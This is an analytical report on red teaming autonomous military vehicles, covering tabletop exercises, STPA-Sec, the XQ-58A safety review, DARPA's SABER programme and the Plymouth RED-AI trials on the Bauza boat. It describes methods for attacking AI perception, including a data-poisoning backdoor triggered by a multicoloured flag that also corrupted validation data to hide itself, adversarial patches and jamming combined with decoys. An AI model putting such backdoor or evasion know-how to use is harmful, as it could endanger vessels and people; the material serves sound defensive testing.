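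These documents are used in a cyber tabletop, a wargame in which people talk through attacks without carrying them out. A programme can hold one before it has a detailed design, using stated assumptions or a similar system's design instead. Three teams take part. The control team runs the exercise and takes notes. The operational team consists of future users, defenders and maintainers, plus engineers who can explain the system. The opposing team, usually four to eight people with experience of attacking and defending computers, tries to stop the mission.

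The exercise has four steps:

1. **Preparation** typically takes 30 to 60 days. The control team decides which systems to include, the operational team's leader writes a mission, and the opposing team's leader writes a plan to defeat it. They also agree on scales for scoring how likely each attack is to succeed and how much it would harm the mission.
2. **The exercise** usually takes three to five days. The operational team explains its mission hour by hour. The opposing team then presents its attacks one at a time, stating the target, the intended effect, the timing and any assumptions. Both teams discuss whether the attack would work and how the crew could get round it.
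3. **Analysis** takes place over three working meetings. A smaller group settles the scores and records existing and proposed defences.
4. **Reporting** turns the results into recommendations in order of priority. The control team places each attack on a five-by-five grid of likelihood against impact, and combines separate attacks into longer stories that show how an enemy might use them together.

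The department's sample mission shows how much a team can find without any hardware. Two drones take turns watching a training camp for 24 hours. Each can stay over the camp for at most six hours, the flight takes half an hour each way, and maintenance between flights takes up to five hours. A drone can therefore need six hours to fly home, undergo maintenance and return. The schedule has no slack because the other drone can't stay over the camp any longer than that.

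An enemy who could trigger a false fault that adds 90 minutes to the maintenance would leave the camp unwatched for that time. On the department's sample impact scale, which runs from 1 to 5, a delay of 1 to 2.5 hours scores 4. The planners could keep a third drone ready, shorten the maintenance or accept the gap.

The sample mission also assumes that all satellite communications are fully operational. Assumptions like this keep an exercise manageable, but they can exclude the most important attacks. A tabletop exercise for the US Navy's drone boats with the same assumption would have missed an outage like the one that cut off two dozen of them in August 2025. Someone should challenge the list of assumptions before the exercise begins.

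The opposing team's attacks have to be plausible, but nobody has to show that they work. The department describes the results as a representative set of attacks, which later tests should check and extend. The rule of presenting one effect at a time makes it easier to find a defence for each step of an attack, but it may hide attacks whose steps look harmless separately. For example, jamming the patrol boat's link for five minutes might score low, and so might a decoy that the supervisor would recognise. Together they could work, because the supervisor can't see the decoy while the link is down. The control team combines attacks only when it writes the report, after most participants have left.

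### STPA and a boat that loses its link

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the harm and works backwards. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person or program that commands something else, and accidents can happen when a controller gives a command that is wrong in the circumstances, even if every part is working.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an autonomous drone approaching an aircraft carrier. The drone estimates the crosswind from its own sideways drift at altitude, concludes that the wind is too strong and breaks off the landing, although it has too little fuel to try again. The remote operator has a report that the wind at the landing site is fine, so he or she expects the drone to land and does not force it down. Nothing has broken, but the drone and the operator have different, incomplete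 information.

The method has four steps. To illustrate them, suppose the patrol boat has lost its radio link and has to decide whether to continue its patrol.

The first step is to list the losses the owner wants to avoid and the hazards, which are the dangerous states that could lead to those losses. For the navy, the losses are someone being hurt, the boat being captured and a raid going unnoticed. The hazards include a boat too close to other vessels, a boat in waters where an enemy can seize it, and a harbour approach that nobody is watching. Each hazard implies a design constraint, for example that the supervisor must always know when the approach is unwatched.

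In step two, the analysts draw the control structure. The supervisor gives orders to the boat's planner, which gives orders to the rudder and engine. Information comes back from the sensors to the planner and from the planner to the supervisor. The drawing makes it obvious that orders and reports share the same radio link, so when the boat stops receiving orders, the supervisor also stops receiving information.

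Step three is to take each order in the drawing and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA has four types of unsafe control action. For the planner's order to return to base, they might look like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example on the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the order when it is needed | The boat carries on although its position estimate is unreliable, and drifts into hostile waters |
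| The controller gives the order when it causes a hazard | The boat goes home during a raid and leaves the approach unwatched |
| The controller gives the order too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The boat leaves before its replacement arrives, or turns back without enough fuel to get home |
| The controller stops the order too soon or continues it too long | The boat turns round each time the link flickers, or keeps heading home after the link has recovered |

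Step four is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The boat might go home during a raid because the only information its planner has is that the radio has been silent for ten minutes. The supervisor might not send a replacement because the screen still shows the boat at its last reported position. An ordinary safety analysis might attribute the silence to a storm. In STPA-Sec, the security version, analysts follow the same steps but also consider how an adversary could cause the unsafe action, here by jamming the link.

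The table shows that neither "always return" nor "always continue" is a safe requirement. The navy could instead have the boat continue for a set time, as long as it has enough fuel and its radar readings match its position estimate. The supervisor's screen would show how old the last report was, and the supervisor would send another boat when reports stopped. After the set time, the first boat would withdraw to a meeting point chosen for that patrol.

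A red team should then attack the new rule. An enemy could jam one boat to draw a second out of its sector, then raid that sector. The navy might respond by holding one boat in reserve. This costs money, but it is much easier to plan for before the navy has decided how many boats to buy. Trying out such a change at the concept stage takes an afternoon and some redrawing.

### Fifty issues found after the safety reviews

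The best documented use of STPA on an autonomous military aircraft came late in development. In July 2023 the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron first let machine-learning software fly an XQ-58A, a drone in the military's largest size class. The software had learned in simulation through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and it sent the drone commands for roll, throttle and how hard to pull up or push down. Separate programmes had developed the drone and the software before engineers combined them.

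The test team already had several layers of protection. The drone's own computer kept each command within a minimum and maximum, and switched the learned program off if the aircraft passed set limits on speed or altitude. The program had been trained to stay within limits and could also switch itself off. People could take over at any time and had instructions for when to do so.

Ryan Bowers, a flight test engineer with the squadron, and John Thomas of MIT applied STPA with a team of experts before the flight. They held three sessions totalling 11 days, including training in the method. They treated the learned program as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections would still work.

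Bowers and Thomas report three main findings. First, the drone's computer limited the size of each command but did not check combinations of commands or their history, so a series of permitted commands could make the aircraft swing more and more widely. Second, the team could not easily change the limits at which the program switched off, so it could test that protection only by flying the aircraft up to the real limits. Third, the remote pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" when the learned program was not in control.

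The team did this work after the airworthiness and safety reviews that the Air Force required. According to the Department of Defense, it found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Nobody knows how many of the 50 would have caused an accident, but they are good evidence that the required reviews had left gaps. They are weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, since experts might also have found many of the issues by spending 11 more days on a different kind of review.

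The changes were procedural because the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas call some of them "band-aids" and recommend using STPA during design. Engineers could then have given the pilot a clear indicator or made the limits adjustable, leaving the crew with fewer extra rules to follow.

The analysis concerned safety, so it does not show how well STPA finds deliberate attacks. But an enemy might be able to exploit some of the same flaws. A pilot who wrongly believes that the program is in control may respond late, and an enemy who learned what leads to this confusion could try to cause it.

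### Attackers who use the same method

The drone-swarm wargame at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested whether attackers, like defenders, could use STPA-Sec. Walsh and colleagues reasoned that attackers exploit the same design flaws that cause accidents, so a method for preventing accidents might also help an attacker choose targets.

The defenders followed the usual four steps with full knowledge of their system. The red team changed each step to suit an attacker who had only partial knowledge:

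- It chose which losses it wanted to cause.
- It worked out what any drone guarding a base would have to do, such as plan a route, avoid obstacles and recognise things worth reporting.
- It looked for unsafe control actions in those tasks.
- It favoured attacks that should work against many possible designs, and listed what it would need to find out before trying them.

The red team identified five essential tasks, and all five turned out to exist in the defenders' system. Of its 21 proposed attacks, 20 were relevant to that system. They included draining the drones' batteries, overloading the network and deceiving the image recogniser. The team also warned that a drone might become uncontrollable, a hazard the defenders had missed.

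These results matter for concept-stage work because a red team that has no design yet, much like an attacker who has not seen one, has to reason from what the system must do. The wargame suggests such reasoning can produce relevant attacks, and a navy could try it as soon as it has written down the patrol boat's tasks. But Walsh and colleagues report on only one scenario and mention no comparison team that worked without STPA-Sec, so the red team may have done well because its members were good at finding attacks.

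The wargame also helped to separate the defences that the two sides could judge by argument from those that needed a practical test. If programme staff learn this early, they can plan and pay for the tests before the design is fixed.

### Judgement, probabilities and imagined enemies

The quality of these analyses depends heavily on who does them. The Department of Defense warns that STPA results may vary widely with the analysts' skill and which experts take part. Cyber tabletops have the same problem, and the Department of War calls the opposing team's leader the most important role in the exercise.

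In the drone wargame, the two teams named most of the same hazards, but the defenders missed more than half of the attacks. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that analysts may agree more easily on what could go wrong than on how an enemy would cause it. A programme could have two groups work out the possible attacks separately and then compare their lists. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with operators and testers present, so a second group would take up a lot of experts' time, though still much less work than redesigning a boat.

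Another objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. A manager who can afford ten repairs gets little help from an unranked list of 50 problems. The cyber tabletop does rank its findings, but its likelihood scores largely reflect the participants' judgement.

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody has failure data for a boat that hasn't been built. Even if the data existed, past frequencies would be a poor guide because an enemy chooses when and how to attack. Many early fixes, such as showing the age of the last report on the supervisor's screen, are also cheap enough to make without knowing the odds of failure. The reply is weaker for expensive changes like buying a reserve boat. For those, the analysis can identify what to test, and the navy should wait for some test results if it can.

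Ranking risks by judgement can also place a real weakness too low. The staff officers who discussed American drones' unencrypted video in 2004 would probably have rated interception by insurgents as unlikely on a five-by-five risk grid. The Department of War now tells opposing teams to consider the simplest workable methods first, which might have drawn attention to the unencrypted video.

The hardest problem is that people tend to imagine adversaries who resemble themselves. The Defense Science Board warned against expecting adversaries to use autonomy as the United States does, since they may accept fewer restrictions. Shared libraries of past attacks, which the Department of War encourages, save time and remind teams of known methods. But they could make the problem worse if a busy team uses only attacks from the library.

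STPA-Sec reduces the problem because it starts with the unsafe action. Analysts can see that the patrol boat should not leave during a raid, whoever the raiders are and whatever they believe. The analysts still have to imagine how someone could make the boat leave. The board suggested a "ladder" of exercises in which attackers and defenders take turns, each using what the other side learned in the previous round. This should take both sides beyond their first ideas, though both may still overlook the same things.

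## Red teaming a working system before it is fielded

A working prototype lets a red team try attacks that participants in a design-stage exercise could only discuss. Because these attacks can cause real damage, much of the work happens before the first one. If the team jams satellite signals too widely, a passing ferry may lose its position, and a patrol boat under attack may hit a yacht.

### Agreeing the rules, attacking and testing again

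Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, divide an assessment into five parts. They developed the procedure, which they call RED-AI, at the University of Plymouth and consulted owners of AI systems and cyber-security leaders about it. For the hypothetical patrol boat, it might go like this:

1. The red team and the navy settle the scope. They agree on what the team may attack, on which dates and with how much access, whom to call if something goes wrong, and who will learn of any flaws. The rules of engagement might allow jamming on a closed range but forbid it near a public harbour.
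2. The team gathers information and builds a threat model. It collects what an enemy could find in public, such as brochures and research papers, along with the navy's internal documents. It uses them to pick promising attacks, because trying everything would cost too much.
3. The team attacks the boat's models, sensors and links, and considers how an enemy would deliver each attack in practice. It then ranks the attacks by how easy they are, what the enemy would gain and what they do to the boat.
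4. The team reports its findings and suggests defences. It also lists the assumptions it made and the parts it could not test properly.
5. The navy makes repairs, and the team attacks again to see whether they work. Further retests follow from time to time, because new kinds of attack keep appearing.

The meaning of the results depends largely on the threat model. A smuggler may have paint and a view of the harbour, whereas a foreign intelligence service may have someone inside the company that trains the boat's perception model. A boat that withstands the smuggler's attacks may still be vulnerable to the intelligence service's, so the red team should state which adversary it simulated.

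The team and the owner also have to decide how much the attackers may know. A white-box attacker has complete access to the model's internal settings, a black-box attacker can only observe how the model responds, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. For its own exercises, DARPA adds a "hidden-box" level, in which the attacker presumably cannot even query the model.

Full access helps a team find weaknesses faster, while limited access gives a better idea of how hard an enemy would have to work. A team cannot forget what it has learned, so it makes sense to start with little access and add more later, or to use two teams.

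Ranking the attacks requires tracing each one's effect on the mission. Suppose a painted hull fools the patrol boat's camera every time, but the raid still fails because the radar reports a craft and the supervisor sends a launch to look. Another attack might only delay the alert by three minutes, but it would matter more than the painted hull if the raiders need two minutes to reach the harbour.

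### A Royal Navy boat and its smaller stand-in

Walter and colleagues tried RED-AI on Bauza, an experimental uncrewed Royal Navy boat that the University of Plymouth operates. Bauza supports submarine hunting by lowering probes that measure sound, temperature and pressure in the water. An operator ashore normally steers it over the Starlink satellite network.

If the link to the operator fails, the boat could drift with the wind and tide, or carry on with nobody watching for other vessels. Engineers added a dropout protection module to avoid both. It runs a vision model on images from the front camera. The boat continues its mission unless the model detects an object, in which case it stops and waits for the operator to reconnect. While the link works, the same model marks objects on the operator's screen.

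During an outage, Bauza depends on only one camera and one model to avoid a collision. An enemy could also exploit the waiting rule easily, without tampering with the model, by jamming the link and floating almost anything the model recognises in front of the camera. The boat would stay where it was.

To gather information, Walter and colleagues read documents, talked to staff and checked the developers' software against a public database of known flaws. They found several flaws rated high or critical in common machine-learning tools. Updates would fix most of them, and most could not affect the model after deployment. The vision model was a version of YOLOv8, an open-source object detector, which the developers had trained on marine pictures using a cloud service.

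The gaps around the model were more worrying. Nothing checked incoming images for tampering, there were no defences against attacks on AI, and there was no second type of sensor to verify the camera's output. The module was also missing from the station's software records, so someone fixing a newly discovered flaw might overlook it.

A poisoned model controlling a large, heavy boat would have been dangerous in a busy port. For the riskiest trials, the researchers put the same model on a much smaller boat called Yellow Tin and kept manual control of the throttle throughout. They did other work in Plymouth Sound, in a laboratory for maritime equipment and at a NATO exercise in Portugal. A stand-in like Yellow Tin is useful for learning what the model will detect, but less reliable for learning what would then happen on the larger boat, because a small boat turns and stops differently and probably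 carries its camera closer to the water.

### The flag that Bauza's model had learned to misread

The main attack poisoned the training data to give the model a backdoor. The researchers imagined a disgruntled employee with brief physical access to a developer's computer, and wrote a program to alter the stored pictures and labels. Most of the antivirus software they tried did not detect the program, because it did nothing that resembled ordinary malware.

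The program added a multicoloured patch, the trigger, to pictures of vessels and changed their labels to a new category. It altered both the training pictures and those developers use to check a model's accuracy, so the routine checks looked normal.

On the water, the poisoned model recognised vessels correctly until a multicoloured flag came into view. It then immediately mislabelled the vessel, even from far away, and the boat hit that vessel.

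The study leaves the cause of the collision somewhat unclear. It states that the module responds in the same way to every object, so a mislabeled vessel should still have stopped the boat. But it also describes the trigger category as undetected, which suggests that the module ignored anything with that label. If so, engineers could make the module stop for every detected object, whatever its label, and this attack might then fail without any change to the model.

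The researchers tested trigger patches ranging in size from a sheet of A4 paper to PVC sheets of two metres by one. Bright patches worked at longer distances than ones in marine camouflage colours, and large patches worked at longer distances than small ones. The position of the sun was also a key factor, and the attack was most consistent with the light behind the moving boat.

Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the attack, but they also made the model worse at recognising ordinary vessels, so leaving the housing dirty is not a useful defence. The attack needs bright colours, and a human lookout would normally notice a large rainbow-coloured sheet, but the module takes over only when the link is down and nobody ashore can see the sheet.

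Walter and colleagues give no success rate for the backdoor and do not measure how much each condition mattered. They recommend a larger study to do that. Their trial shows that the attack can work at sea, which most laboratory studies cannot show, but a navy could not use it to estimate how often the attack would work.

### Other attacks on Bauza, and the defences

The researchers also tested or considered several attacks that leave the training data alone.

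| Attack | How they tested it | Result | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight changes across a whole image | Digitally | Confidence that a boat was present fell from 0.82 to below the detection threshold of 0.3 | Less likely, because the attacker must alter the live camera feed |
| Changes to a few pixels | Digitally | One pixel did little; 50 had limited success | Less likely, for the same reason |
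| A patch on a vessel's wheelhouse | Digitally | A vessel detected with a confidence of 0.57 disappeared | One of the most likely, because it needs no access to the boat |
| Stealing the model | Not tested | None | Minimal risk while the boat is operating |

The reasoning about the altered camera feed is a good example of judging an attack by its place in the whole system. The camera supplies 60 frames a second, and calculating effective changes to them takes time. An attacker who could get at the feed could probably also take over the boat's control computer by simpler means, so an impressive result against the model adds little to what that attacker can already do.

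The evidence is weakest for the wheelhouse patch, although the researchers thought it one of the most likely attacks. They pasted the patch into a picture rather than testing a real one at sea. Rain, waves and difficult light had already lowered the model's confidence in that picture, so the patch didn't have to lower it as much as it would on a clear day. Sun and salt would presumably affect a printed patch as they affected the backdoor's trigger.

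As a defence against poisoning, the researchers trained a second neural network to spot altered pictures. It had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. In a dataset with 100 poisoned pictures, it would find about 71, miss about 29 and wrongly flag about 10 clean ones. People could quickly check the 81 flagged pictures by hand, but the 29 missed ones would stay in the training data. Walter and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers poisoned less than 0.1% of a dataset, so even a few missed pictures can be dangerous.

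Training the model further on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. The researchers recommend the usual restrictions on access to training data, adversarial training and several kinds of sensor. They also recommend storing a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal changes, cleaning up images before they reach the model, and hiding its confidence scores from anyone who does not need them. An attacker could blind all but one sensor and deceive that one, so the way the boat weighs conflicting readings would need its own test.

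The published study omits the reporting and retesting parts of RED-AI, so it does not show whether Bauza resisted the same attacks after repairs. The team also may not have been fully independent. The study credits the dropout module to an unpublished 2023 work by A. Barrett, evidently the Aaron Barrett who was one of the study's three authors. His knowledge of the module must have saved the team weeks. The team found many faults in the module, so they do not seem to have been protecting it, but an outsider might have questioned the waiting rule as well as the model.

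### Cooperative search and adversarial assessment

The Plymouth researchers worked openly with the boat's owner. Cyber specialists in US operational testing begin in much the same way, then change their approach.

The first stage is a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, in which testers work with the programme's staff, study the design and look for as many weaknesses as they can. In the later adversarial assessment, a red team plays an enemy trying to stop a mission while an ordinary crew and its cyber defenders try to carry it out. DARPA lists these as the last two of six phases in the department's cyber testing, after a similar pair during development.

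On the patrol boat, cooperative testers might discover that the update channel accepts unsigned software. An adversarial team might send false position signals during a night patrol, without telling the supervisor, to see whether anyone notices before the boat leaves its sector. The supervisor might catch the error within a minute because the shore radar shows a different position. Or the supervisor might believe the boat's reported position over the radar's, a weakness that inspecting the software would not reveal.

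The cooperative stage comes first so that engineers can remove easy openings, such as factory-set passwords, before the adversarial team starts. That team has limited time with the crew, and if it can get in through an easy opening, it may never need to try anything harder. This order works only if the schedule leaves engineers time for repairs, because otherwise the adversarial team will break in through holes that the first team has already reported.

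Under the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual that replaced the 2018 cyber-testing rules, testers judge whether the system and its users can prevent an attack, limit its effects, and recover from it. Testers must also check that repairs work. Programmes have to repeat cooperative testing for each major purchasing decision, but whether they repeat adversarial tests depends on the purchasing route they follow. A programme on a faster route might therefore have many lists of weaknesses but little evidence about how its crew copes with an attack.

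Those rules cover military systems in general. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### What testers found in American weapons

The best public evidence on how weapons fare in such tests is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO auditors read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons and interviewed staff from nine major programmes. They found that operational testers routinely discovered vulnerabilities that could stop a mission. Using fairly simple tools, testers took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed.

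Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?* describes a case in which two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Other teams watched operators' screens in real time, or copied, changed and deleted data. One team made the operators' terminals display a message to insert two quarters to continue.

The flaws were often basic. WABE's *Cyber Tests Showed 'Nearly All' New Pentagon Weapons Vulnerable To Attack* mentions passwords that testers guessed in seconds, factory passwords that nobody had changed, and known flaws that nobody had fixed. Programme officials nevertheless told the auditors their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

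GAO chose the nine programmes deliberately and warned that they do not represent all weapons. It also noted that programmes might fix flaws found in development before fielding, so the results can't supply a failure rate. GAO withheld the systems' names and gave no separate figures for autonomous weapons. But an autonomous boat also needs passwords, networks and encrypted links, so a red team that tests only the vision model could miss the easiest way in.

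These cases support red teaming before fielding, because the testers found serious flaws while engineers could still fix them. They give less support to the Defense Science Board's claim that some weaknesses will escape discovery until later, since guessing a factory-set password needs no new knowledge. GAO came closer to that claim. It judged that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total, because testers had not examined every programme and their tests did not cover the full range of threats.

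More recent public information on autonomous systems mostly covers preparation for testing. In its report for the 2024 fiscal year, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, described working with developers of autonomous vessels to identify the necessary test infrastructure and develop test methods. This suggests that testers did not yet have settled methods for these vessels, but it does not show whether the vessels are safe.

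### SABER and the gap between laboratory and battlefield

In March 2025 DARPA invited bids for SABER, a programme to build a model red team for AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones. DARPA argued that laboratory researchers usually control what the AI model sees and have full access to its internal settings. But on a battlefield an attacker first has to get at the system. The attack then has to work despite changes in light, weather, distance and viewing angle, as well as the sensor's own processing.

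For this reason DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve in practice. That is reasonable for a single printed patch, which can only lose effectiveness outdoors, but doubtful for combinations of attacks. A red team might use a network intrusion to learn which model a vehicle runs, print a patch designed for that model and jam the sensor that would have exposed the patch. Few laboratory studies include all three steps, so their results are not an upper bound on what the combination can achieve. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data and links around it.

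In SABER, some contractors develop attack techniques and another combines them into one toolkit. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks, and other research groups supply the vehicles. DARPA eventually wants to have a software agent that examines a description of a system and recommends which attacks to try.

The plan contains two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting about a week.

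| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain | A drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imager, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Cameras, possibly a thermal imager |
| What the red team tries to reduce | The vehicle's average speed | The share of missions the drone completes |
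| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

The attackers start without passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the model. They may use network intrusion or electronic warfare, but only to affect the AI. If they found a factory-set password on the ground vehicle, for example, they could use it to corrupt the vision model but not to steer the vehicle directly. This limit keeps the research focused on the least understood attacks, but a vehicle could do well in SABER and still have the basic flaws that GAO described.

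DARPA will measure the red team with one number:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights, θ₁ to θ₃, add up to 1 and reflect what matters most in a particular operation. A higher R means a more effective red team. The team sets a baseline in the first experiment using existing techniques, and DARPA expects R to rise above that baseline by 10%, then 20% and finally 40%.

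Suppose the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.7, which makes R about 1.43. If the team cut T and C to 0.4 and P stayed at 0.7, R would rise by 40% to 2. The attacks would be faster and cheaper, but the vehicle would lose no more speed than before. Cheap, fast attacks are dangerous because an enemy can repeat them, but anyone who wants to know how much the attacks slow the vehicle needs P reported separately.

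Practice may also skew the comparison with the baseline, which DARPA is using to find out whether a red team with the new tools does better than one without them. The red team returns to the same kind of vehicle for months, so some of its improvement may come from experience with the vehicle. A second team with the same practice but only the old tools would help to separate the two effects.

SABER also does not cover the full cycle of repair and retest. DARPA told bidders that the red team would share feedback with the vehicles' developers, but that making the vehicles more robust was outside the programme. The developers will need another way to show that their repairs work.

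DARPA awarded contracts to BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin on 1 February 2026, almost a year after the call for bids. Lockheed Martin's was worth about $4.7 million. DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs instead of fixing a price, partly because it had little or no past data for estimating the cost of the work. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

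If DARPA counts the 24 months from February, the first exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027. No results were public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of how the vehicles are doing, because exercise participants need secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication.

### How much a successful or failed attack proves

A successful red-team attack shows that a weakness exists in the version tested, under the test conditions and with the access the team had. Whether an enemy could use the weakness depends on the steps the red team skipped. Suppose a backdoor like the one on Bauza works nine times in ten once the trigger is in view. If an enemy has a 5% chance of gaining access to the training data and a 50% chance of showing the trigger at the right moment, the attack's overall chance of success is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 2%.

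That figure can understate the danger. An enemy who can wait for good light and a narrow channel might raise the 50% close to 100%. If he reaches the training data, he corrupts every boat that runs the model. Engineers should therefore spend most of their effort on the step that is easiest to block, which here is probably access to the data.

The same arithmetic helps assess the objection of officials who dismissed test results as unrealistic. The objection is fair if the red team started with a password that no enemy could plausibly obtain, but not if the team merely did in a week what an enemy could do in a year. This is hard to settle fairly after a bad result, when a delay would cost money, so the navy and the red team could agree before the test on what access is realistic and which findings would postpone fielding.

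A failed attack is harder to interpret. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the boat has a serious flaw, and d the probability that this red team would find such a flaw if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a flaw remains is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 50% and a team good enough to find four flaws in five hands in a clean report, the probability falls to about 17%. The same report from a team that would find only one in five lowers it only to about 44%, so the navy has learned very little.

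The owner seldom knows d, but the team's record and access give some idea of it. A team's failure to break in means more if the team has broken into similar systems before and, this time, had the source code and design documents and enough time to study them, as in DARPA's programme on provably secure software.

Retests need new attacks as well as old ones, as the Go program KataGo showed. If engineers train Bauza's model to recognise vessels flying the multicoloured flag, a striped flag may still fool it. The red team should also attack the version that the navy intends to field, because an attack that fails on a prototype may succeed on a boat with a new camera.

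## Red teaming after fielding, during updates and in training

Once the patrol boat is in service, a red team can attack it as it now operates, with its current software, the links the navy has added since delivery, and a crew that has formed habits over months of service. The team still needs permission and an agreed scope. Red teaming differs from monitoring, in which staff collect data from ordinary patrols and look for signs of trouble. It also differs from incident response, in which staff act after something seems to have gone wrong and try to limit the damage, find the cause and get the boat working again.

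Monitoring rarely reveals a weakness that nobody has triggered. Suppose a certain hull pattern makes the boat's perception model overlook a raiding craft. The logs will look normal until someone uses the pattern, and perhaps even then, because a craft that the model overlooks may leave no entry. A red team would paint the pattern on a craft and sail it past the boat. The team could also check whether the monitoring staff noticed and how long the incident responders took to work out what had happened.

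A crew on duty might mistake a real attack for part of the exercise. A few people outside the crew should therefore know the red team's schedule, so that they can recognize a real attack and stop the exercise at once.

### What the Pentagon recommends after delivery

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook calls assessments at this stage post-acceptance testing. The department expects future autonomous systems to need it because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many failures with grave consequences are very rare.

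Suppose a dangerous failure happens once in 10,000 sorties. In 300 test sorties, testers have about a 3% chance of seeing it. A fleet of 50 boats that each sail once a day makes 18,250 sorties a year, which gives about an 84% chance of at least one such failure. The navy will therefore probably first see the failure in service, and it will need good records to work out what happened. This reasoning applies better to accidents than to attacks, because an enemy who has found a weakness may save it for a war.

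The department recommends logging how fielded systems perform, collecting user reports and running regular tests in realistic and difficult scenarios. It also recommends that dedicated red teams try to exploit vulnerabilities or cause failures in fielded systems. That goes beyond the Defense Science Board's formal 2016 recommendation, which covered only development. But the guidebook is advisory, and the department notes that its practices may not suit every programme, so a manager who is short of money can leave out the red team.

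Continuous testing, a related practice in the guidebook, replaces separate test phases with short cycles that run from early development into service. Engineers automate many of the tests, connect real hardware to simulated surroundings and use each result to plan the next test. The main purpose is to check that updates do not introduce new problems.

The Department of Defense lists several drawbacks of these practices. Testing in service needs people and equipment for as long as the system lasts, and it can interrupt operations. Repeated test attacks also wear vehicles out, so a programme may need spares. The lost patrol time can be small. A fleet of ten boats that gives up one boat for one week a month loses 12 of its 520 boat-weeks a year, or about 2%. A programme will probably have more trouble finding skilled attackers than spare boats.

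The department also warns that contracts may not support continuous testing, that current policy does not always allow it, and that such testing gets harder as systems grow. For example, if the navy bought the boat as a finished product, it may have no right to examine the vision model and no agreement on who pays for a repair three years later. Data from fielded systems, like test records, also raises security concerns.

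Continuous testing also relies on a single, collaborative test team, which could weaken a red team's independence. The navy could keep the red team outside the test team and regularly replace some of the red team's members.

### When to attack the system again

A full assessment after every small repair would be wasteful, so the navy needs to decide in advance which events call for one.

| Event | What may have changed | A first attack to try |
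|---|---|---|
| New software or a new model | The boat's behaviour, including in parts that nobody edited | Earlier attacks, then variations on them |
| A new link | The routes by which false data can reach the boat | False reports from the newly connected system |
| A new mission or area | The enemy and the conditions | Whatever the old mission allowed designers to ignore, such as jamming |
| A captured boat | What the enemy knows | Forged orders, by a team with a complete boat to study |
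| A newly published attack | The methods available to the enemy | The published attack, on the version now in service |
| More authority for the machine | The chance that a person will stop a mistake | Attacks that failed earlier only because an operator stepped in |

An increase in a weapon's authority is easy to overlook because its code may stay the same. Just Security notes that some weapons could operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A commander's order could remove the human check on such a weapon. Tests in which a person caught the weapon's error would then no longer be evidence that it is safe to use.

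New links between systems can also appear quickly. According to CSIS, the US Army brought large contractors together at Fort Carson in May 2026 for Operation Jailbreak, a short effort to get their systems to exchange data. With yearly assessments, connections made this way could go unassessed for months.

The navy will know about its own updates, but someone has to follow published research and reports of lost vehicles. A fixed date for the next assessment helps in case that person misses something. Comparing each update with the last version the red team attacked also helps, because small changes can add up. If each of ten monthly updates changes the vision model's answers on 3% of a fixed set of pictures, the tenth could differ from that version on as many as 30%.

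### Directive 3000.09 and weapons that change

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets rules for weapons that change after testing. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would cover the patrol boat only if the navy armed it.

Suppose the navy fits a gun to the boat. After the initial operational tests, testers have to check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features. They also look for new operating states. The boat's states might be patrolling, following, warning, firing and returning home. The Pentagon's operational testing office requires separate tests for a new state, such as following a craft with the radar off. If engineers change which states can lead to which, for example by letting the boat go from following to firing without a warning, the whole system may need another round of operational tests.

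A new vision model could make the boat far more likely to fire without adding a state or a route between states. Testers who compared only the lists of states would find no difference. The general rule about safety features still covers the update, but testers would have to check how often the boat moves from one state to the next and what triggers each move.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Because each version is compared with the approved weapon rather than with the previous version, a series of small updates should eventually lead to a new review, provided somebody tracks their combined effect.

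The rule is less helpful when the enemy changes but the weapon does not. If an enemy buys better jammers, the navy has to rely on the directive's separate duty to monitor the design and the surroundings for changes that call for more testing. The directive requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt, but it does not mention red teams. A programme could arguably comply by repeating a fixed list of attacks, even though an adaptive adversary would change its attacks.

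Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases, but the testing rules still apply.

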